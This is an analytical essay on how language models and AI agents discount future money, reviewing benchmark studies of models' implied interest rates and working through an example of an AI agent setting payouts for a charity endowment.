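Users are more likely to describe what they want in words than to state an interest rate. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested how 12 models responded to such descriptions. The models chose between small sums a few weeks apart, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They were prompted to be future-oriented in one version and present-oriented in another.

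Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason at some length before answering, shifted strongly in the right direction. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Some of the other models gave the same answer to every prompt, some answered almost at random, and GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented. No model's answers depended on whether the prompt placed it in Iran, the United States or Europe.

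This seems to conflict with the accuracy that Fish and colleagues found. Both teams tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which followed a stated interest rate correctly 98% of the time but misapplied an instruction to be future-oriented. One likely reason is that a stated rate determines exactly where the model should switch, while "future-oriented" does not. The answer format also differed, as Fish and colleagues asked for an explanation, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues asked for the number of the question at which the model would switch and "NOTHING ELSE".

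The tiny stakes also make the second test insensitive to ordinary interest rates. Someone indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks is discounting at about 95% a year, so choosers with yearly rates of 4% and 40% should both wait for the extra cent. The experiment can show whether an instruction moves a model between extreme and milder impatience, but not whether a user could lower the model's rate from 8% to 4% by asking it to think ahead.

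### A questionnaire for people

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, 27 questions that psychologists use to measure patience in people. They estimated the daily discount rate k, which is lower for more patient respondents, at 0.0016 for a Claude model and a Gemini model and 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.013 for people without a drug problem. On this measure, these three models were five to eight times as patient as people.

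These models still look impatient next to the ones in *EconEvals*. At a k of 0.0016, a chooser would need about $126 in 160 days to give up $100 today. At the six-month rates that Fish and colleagues report, no Claude or Gemini model would need more than about $106. The questionnaire offers only a few widely spaced trade-offs, so it gives a rough estimate and can't distinguish well between low interest rates.

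Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a second method, in which they raised the later sum in each question until the model switched to it, stopping at 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018 with this method, which made it somewhat less patient than people. It had appeared five times as patient as people with the first method.

Asking Qwen3-4B to reason in writing made its choices worse. On 17 of the 27 questions, the search found no switching point. The model preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, and had earlier cited inflation as a reason to turn down $85. When playing a heroin user, Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake, choosing to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. An interest rate can't usefully summarise choices like these. Both Qwen models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the generally high consistency scores in *EconEvals*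 suggest the problem is less serious in larger models.

### Temporal preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the part of a model that produces these choices. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read or change the numbers that pass between them. In one method, activation patching, they take two prompts that lead to different choices, copy some of the model's internal activity while processing one prompt into its processing of the other, and see whether the choice changes.

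Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially a component in layer 24 that moves information between words. Activity there was ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. The model turned this graded information into a choice between sooner and later at the boundary between the user's message and its reply.

The team could also change the choice directly by adding a particular pattern of numbers at layer 22, which multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. A developer might eventually use this method to adjust patience without retraining a model or relying on prompts. But this strength isn't measured in percentage points a year, so changing a model's rate from 5% to 3% would take trial and error. Besides patience, the same layers carry information about whether a chain of reasoning contains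 mistakes.

The model stored information about time but did not always use it well. The researchers offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, often with a deadline. If the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the later sum about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first in the prompt. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

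Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule of taking the earlier sum for any deadline under ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly would also switch to the larger sum at ten years, because that is when it arrives. Their better evidence is that the order of the options began to affect the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away and both sums would arrive in time.

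The order of the options mattered even more when there was no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 94% of the time when it came second in the prompt and 17% of the time when it came first. Its 55% average mostly reflects this position effect rather than a moderate preference for the future. Claude Opus 4.7 was much steadier, at 96% and 92%.

These long-term choices don't show a precise rate either. Going from $20,000 in six months to $100,000 in ten years is a return of about 18% a year, so choosers with implied interest rates of 4% and 12% should both wait. GPT-5.4 waited in only 62.5% of cases when the later sum was $100,000, but always when it was $300,000. It at least responded to the size of the reward, while most of the other models barely did.

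### From a user's $100 to the next century

Most of these experiments concern small sums that one person would receive within a few years. Applied over a century, GPT-5 mini's 3.8% rate would reduce a benefit to about 2% of its weight, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.4% would reduce it to about a thousandth of 1%. But either model might not discount climate damage this way. Asked to appraise a flood wall, a model might recall the British Treasury's guidance and use the rate given there. Fish and colleagues use their scores mainly to rank models, and leave open whether the interest rates themselves apply in other settings.

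The implied rates also include inflation, because the amounts in the prompts are in ordinary dollars, with no mention of prices. If GPT-5's choices reflect 2% inflation, its 4.9% rate corresponds to a real discount rate of about 2.9%.

Even then, the choices may have little to do with patience. A user who can earn 4% in a savings account should take $100 now over $103 in a year, however much she cares about next year, because the $100 would grow to $104 by then. A model that has learned typical interest rates from its training text could produce many of the answers in *EconEvals* without any pure time preference. Subtracting the wealth effect would not recover δ either, because this is residual calibration again and the result depends on the value of μ.

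In these questions, the person who waits is also the person who gets the money. A model could be very patient with a user's savings and still give little weight to people born after her death, or the reverse. To measure the two separately, researchers would have to vary who benefits as well as when, and ask about lives or health as well as dollars.

All the tests use separate questions. No model managed an account for months and then had to decide whether to keep to its earlier plan. A curve fitted to one-off answers can suggest that an agent will reverse its choice, but confirming this requires a test that presents the decision again later.

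The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested them on deadlines and ten-year payments, not on the finely spaced sums that Fish and colleagues used, so there is no comparable interest rate for either. Developers have since released newer models. Gemini's implied rate roughly doubled from one version to the next, so a user who relies on an agent's patience has good reason to state her own rate or retest the agent after every upgrade.

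## How far the climate dispute carries over to an AI delegate

A user can tell an agent what discount rate to apply to her own savings, but it is harder to say what rate an agent should apply to a charity's money, because many of the people the charity will help have not been born. Suppose a charity's trustees put an AI agent in charge of its £100 million endowment. The charity makes grants to people in one town, has no end date and expects no new donations. Each year the agent decides how much to pay out, and the rest stays invested.

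The investments earn a return, r, of 4% a year after inflation, and μ, applied here to the charity's grants, is 1.25. Under the Ramsey rule, the agent should pay out a constant share of the fund each year, equal to (δ + (μ − 1)r)/μ. The first year's grants are £0.88 million if δ is 0.1%, £1.2 million if it is 0.5% and £2 million if it is 1.5%.

### The argument in steps

The climate dispute suggests an argument about this agent:

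1. An agent that decides when to spend money gives some weight to each date, even if nobody has written a rate down.
2. Evidence about returns, growth and risk settles only part of that weighting.
3. The rest depends on whose welfare counts, and for how much.
4. Whoever sets the weighting therefore makes a value choice.

If the agent pays out £2 million, it treats present and future residents as a planner with a δ of 1.5% would, whatever its developers intended. An agent whose payouts vary erratically from year to year has no single δ, but each payout still favours some residents over others. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, makes a similar claim about individuals. He treats a person as several present and future selves who want different things, and argues that an agent always sides with one of them. Unless the person has decided otherwise in advance, it sides with the self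 who typed the request.

Some of what the endowment agent needs to know is factual. It can look up past returns and estimate the chance that fraud or a change in the law will end the charity. Like the risk of extinction, that chance adds to the discount rate. If the chance is 1% a year, trustees with a δ of 0.1% would pay out £1.7 million instead of £0.88 million, without caring any less about later residents. But records of returns and fraud don't show how much a benefit to someone in 2126 matters compared with the same benefit today. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about that even though they worked from similar climate science.

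Whose welfare counts is a separate question from how far ahead a system looks. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object that developers train models on what users prefer in the moment, but they don't think a longer horizon is enough. Their example is recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Platforms moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. Return visits still reflect the platform's interest more than the user's wellbeing. Denton and colleagues conclude that developers should state whose welfare a system serves, over what horizon and by which values.

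Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He considers AI systems that follow society's ethical views instead of their designers'. The designers still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs initial answers before it can consult anyone. One of his examples is time preference, for which he cites a review of 41 studies in which people's annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. He attributes much of that range to how researchers measured the rates.

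Pitis (2023) makes a similar point mathematically in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, which studies reinforcement learning agents that serve several principals with different discount factors. He finds a consistent way to combine the principals' aims, but it doesn't determine the agent's overall discount factor. A designer could, for instance, copy the most patient principal's factor or choose one that keeps the principals' weights adding up to 1. Pitis calls this choice "a normative question" and warns researchers not to accept an answer just because it seems to work.

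The claim that evidence does not fully settle how to weigh the future against the present comes mainly from the climate literature. Applying it to an AI agent that manages money is an inference, though Baum comes close to making it.

A sufficiently intelligent AI would not necessarily discover the right rate for itself. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that rationality doesn't require even the constant discounting that economists usually assume. They expect a rational AI with general abilities to disagree with its own earlier plans. Requiring consistency wouldn't settle the rate either. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) works out which discount functions keep an agent to its plans, including functions that change as the agent ages. A constant δ of either 0.1% or 1.5% does this, so a consistent agent could pay out either £0.88 million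 or £2 million.

### Doing what the principal asks

An agent could avoid the problem by using whatever rate its principal gives it. This is usually right for a person's own savings, since she bears the consequences of her own impatience and most recent models can apply a stated rate accurately. The climate dispute has little bearing on such a case because nobody else's welfare is at stake.

Most people don't know their own δ, however, and may describe it badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people convey their attitudes to risk. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made their own choices from 13 new pairs. The agent predicted 74% of these new choices from the earlier choices alone and 71% from the instructions alone, which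 were as useful as two past choices.

The gap is small, and about a quarter of the participants did better with instructions. But participants were no better than chance at telling which agent would serve them better. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing instructions, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as past choices. If the same holds for patience, a personal agent could offer its user a few choices between sums paid sooner and sums paid later, draft a rule from her answers and ask her to approve it.

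Some users will never answer, so the developer still needs a default. Baum makes this point about self-driving cars, whose occupants may not bother to choose between a fast setting and an efficient one. He cites a study in which energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. Going faster saves the occupants time, but the pollution affects other people, some of them not yet born. Even an occupant who states a preference has no special authority over harm to others.

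The trustees of the endowment are in a similar position. They can instruct the agent, but they hold the money for other people, including residents in 2100, who can't agree to anything now. A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another's interests. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies this duty to AI and suggests that a fiduciary system might be more patient than the person it serves. The system could work out what she values by assuming one level of patience, then advise her as if she had more.

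Skalse and Abate's proof suggests that a user's behaviour alone wouldn't give a designer enough information to build a delegate more patient than she is. The designer would also have to decide how much extra patience would be good for her.

Principals change their minds too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that people have preferences at several time horizons, and that it is unclear which should have authority. Suppose the trustees set payouts at 1.2% of the fund and then, after a hard winter, ask the agent for £5 million immediately. They may have learned that poverty in the town is worse than they thought, or they may be reacting to one distressing news report. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes of view and perhaps ignore others, and that people's choices alone don't show which changes to follow. The agent would have to ask the trustees for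 their reasons.

Schrage proposes a charter that the principal writes in advance, under calm conditions. When a later instruction conflicts with it, the agent records the conflict and asks the principal to decide. For the endowment, this would at least make the trustees notice that they were departing from their plan. But a charter that gives calm decisions more authority than urgent ones already favours the future.

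Eventually new trustees will replace the present ones. Pitis proposes a compromise for successive decision-makers, in which the first one's preferences start with full control and gradually lose influence. He tries it on an agent that balances work and play while its principal's tastes change over ten steps. At one setting, the first decision-maker keeps about 97% of the value she would get from permanent control, yet the agent still ends up following the later tastes. The designer must also choose how fast the influence fades.

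### Copying markets or users

A developer might try to keep her own values out of the agent by matching its discount rate to market returns. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that using market rates doesn't avoid value judgments, because economists who do so have already chosen whose views count and how to measure and combine them. He concludes that the descriptive and prescriptive approaches, as economists usually apply them, are equally descriptive and equally prescriptive.

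Some methods are still better than others. Anyone can check a calibration to published returns, and it stops trustees from choosing a δ to suit a favourite project. But they still have to choose its inputs. With a market return of 4% and growth in consumption per person of 2%, the endowment's δ is 1.5% and the first payout is £2 million. With growth of 1.5%, the payout is £2.5 million. If the agent keeps that growth rate but uses a safe return of 2%, δ is about 0.1% and the payout is £0.9 million, almost the same as with Stern's δ.

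Designing an AI delegate to copy its user involves similar choices. Baum imagines an environmentalist who also drives fast. Her car will drive fast if it learns by watching her, but it will save energy if it learns by asking her how she ought to drive. Either method arguably reflects what she really values.

An agent may also influence the behaviour it copies. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*, reports research in which advice from a computerised agent made future delays feel longer and led people to make more impatient financial decisions. An agent that learned from those decisions would mistake the impatience caused by AI advice for its users' own preference, and might then reinforce it. One study can't show how large this effect would be in everyday use, but it is a reason not to treat users' behaviour as independent evidence of their preferences.

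Mazyaki and colleagues want AI assistants to avoid both pushing users towards short-sighted choices and containing hidden value judgements. These aims are hard to combine, because calling a choice short-sighted requires a view about how far ahead people should look. A developer can satisfy both only by making that view public. Fish and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests of patience by measuring how models trade off sooner against later rewards, without treating any discount rate as correct.

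### When δ makes little difference

Much of what an AI agent does has its effects within weeks. Over a month, raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% a year lowers the value of a £100 benefit by about 12p, so an agent that books trains could use either figure with little effect on its users. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports tolerating such differences in limited tasks. It concludes that a principal should delegate every kind of decision only if the agent's values match hers almost perfectly, but that she can reasonably delegate particular kinds of decision to an agent whose values differ moderately from her own.

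Small effects add up when an agent makes the same decision repeatedly. Suppose the endowment agent pays grants monthly. It would start at about £73,000 a month with a δ of 0.1%, or £167,000 with a δ of 1.5%. At first, the monthly difference is less than a tenth of 1% of the fund. After 30 years, though, the fund would be worth £255 million at the lower δ and £182 million at the higher one.

Denton and colleagues describe harm to people's skills that builds up in a similar way. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive when they started using AI and then gradually lost expertise. A hospital that judged the system after a month would have seen only the gain in productivity.

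People with different values of δ may also want the same policy, as philosophers and economists did in the survey by Nesje and colleagues. For example, a trustee with a δ of 0.5% and a μ of 1.25 and a more patient colleague with a δ of 0.1% and a μ of about 1.39 would both want to pay out £1.2 million, so they don't need to argue about δ.

Their agreement depends on the 4% return. If the return fell to 2%, the patient trustee would want to pay out £0.64 million and her colleague £0.80 million. An agent that had recorded only the agreed £1.2 million couldn't infer what either of them would want at 2%.

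### Limits in place of a rate

The trustees could also leave δ unchanged and give the agent explicit limits. They might forbid it to pay out more than 3% of the fund in a year, or require it to keep a reserve for emergencies. Limits work better than δ for concerns such as the risk of ruin or an unreasonable burden on people alive now. They are also easier to understand, since most trustees have a better sense of £1.5 million than of a δ of 0.9%.

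Trust law already works partly in this way. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* describes the prudent investor rule, under which trustees serve their beneficiaries by seeking the best return for the risk they take. A designer could turn this rule into a fairly precise goal, but it covers only how to invest, not when to spend. Trustees also have a duty of impartiality, which forbids them to favour themselves or one beneficiary but leaves them discretion over how to balance beneficiaries' interests. Two agents could therefore follow both rules while one paid out £0.88 million and the other £2 million.

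The tighter the limits, the less the agent's δ matters. A cap of £1.5 million on the first year's grants would restrain an agent with a δ of 1.5% but have no effect on one with a δ of 0.5%. If the trustees required grants of between £1.1 million and £1.3 million that year, the agent's δ would hardly matter, because the trustees would in effect have chosen a value between about 0.4% and 0.6%.

### Five ways to set the endowment's δ

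If the trustees tell the agent to pay out 3% of the fund every year, it will spend at the same rate as a planner with a δ of 2.75%, given a μ of 1.25 and a return of 4%. The table compares this instruction with a market calibration, the median from the 2014 survey of economists, a δ near zero, and a report that gives results for a range of values. All amounts are in today's prices.

| How the agent gets its δ | δ | Grants in the first year | Grants after 50 years | Grants after 100 years |
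|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees' instruction to pay out 3% | 2.75% | £3.0m | £4.9m | £8.2m |
| Market calibration | 1.5% | £2.0m | £5.4m | £14.8m |
| Survey median | 0.5% | £1.2m | £4.9m | £19.7m |
| Near zero | 0.1% | £0.88m | £4.2m | £19.9m |
| Range reported to trustees | 0.1% to 1.5% | £0.88m to £2.0m | £4.2m to £5.4m | £14.8m to £19.9m |

Today's residents do best if the agent follows the trustees' instruction. Compared with the market calibration, the town receives more each year for about 40 years and less after that. The trustees can answer for the decision, but they may not have realised how it affects later residents. If their only reason is impatience, they are giving a benefit a century away about 6% of the weight of one today. They may have a better reason, such as a fear that the charity won't last, so the agent should ask them before inferring their δ.

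With a market-calibrated δ of 1.5%, grants grow at 2% a year, as fast as consumption in the country as a whole. Trustees could defend this as fair because help for each generation of residents would keep pace with general living standards. For about 73 years, the town receives more than it would with a δ near zero, and after that it receives less.

An impartial planner might choose a near-zero δ of 0.1% for the sake of future residents, but many of them would lose by it. Grants would be lower than with a δ of 0.5% every year until about 2123, and the children and grandchildren of today's residents would be among those who receive less. The people who gain would live in the twenty-second century and later, when the charity is already paying out about £20 million a year. After 200 years, they would receive 39% more than with a δ of 0.5%. A trustee who finds this exchange unattractive could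 raise μ instead of δ, as Dasgupta did in the climate debate.

**Survey median.** A δ of 0.5% leads to payouts between those from the market calibration and a δ near zero, and it protects the charity from any one trustee's opinions. But it gives 180 economists a say that the residents don't have, and the economists might have answered differently about a town charity. Using the economists' mean of 1.1% instead would raise the first payout to £1.7 million, and using the philosophers' median of zero would lower it to £0.8 million.

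If the agent reported results for a range of δ, the trustees would learn that the choice more than doubles the first year's grants but changes those after 50 years by less than a third. They could then decide knowing the gains and losses. Somebody still has to choose the ends of the range, and this one leaves out the 2.75% that the trustees' own instruction implied. The report should also vary μ, because with δ fixed at 0.5%, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 increases the first payout from £0.5 million to £1.7 million, a slightly larger change than the whole range of δ produces. The agent also can't act on a range, so it needs a fallback if the trustees never reply.

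This charity's agent would do best to report the range first and then follow the trustees' instruction. This keeps the decision with people who can explain it and makes them less likely to shortchange later residents by accident. Those residents still have nobody to speak for them. Baum discusses giving future generations a proxy, a living person who represents their interests, but someone would have to choose the proxy and decide how much weight to give her opinion.

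### A climate planner and an AI delegate

The endowment resembles climate policy because its effects last for centuries and fall on people who have no say in it. Most AI agents have a much narrower scope. An assistant that manages one user's savings, for example, mainly affects that user, over a few decades at most. The argument over how to weigh generations applies to it only where its decisions affect other people, as a self-driving car's do.

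A user can also consent more easily than a future generation can. She can set a discount rate, overrule the agent or stop using it. But her consent means little if she doesn't know the agent has a typical rate, and few users will have measured it.

A climate planner acts for billions of people who disagree about δ but share one climate. A personal agent usually has one principal, so it can respect her patience without combining it with anyone else's. The endowment agent is in between because its small board of trustees can meet and vote, but the much larger group of beneficiaries can't.

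Mistakes are easier to correct too. If the trustees decide after a year that £2 million was too much and £0.88 million would have been right, the mistake has cost the fund about 1% of its value. They can change the instruction the same day, whereas a government can't easily remove carbon dioxide that has already warmed the planet. This is a good reason to worry less about an agent's δ, provided someone reviews it. If nobody reviewed it for 30 years, the fund would be £73 million smaller than the trustees wanted.

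The comparison with climate policy becomes closer when many copies of an agent share one default. If 10,000 charities with £100 million each used the same agent and never changed its settings, the developer could cut their combined grants from £12 billion a year to £8.8 billion by lowering the default δ from 0.5% to 0.1%. The British Treasury held a public review before it changed its discount rate by half a point, but a company could change the agent's default in a routine update.

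The developer also couldn't assume that the return would stay at 4%, as a single charity can. If enough funds saved more at once, the extra investment would tend to push returns down for everyone. Each charity's trustees would see only their own grants fall by £320,000.
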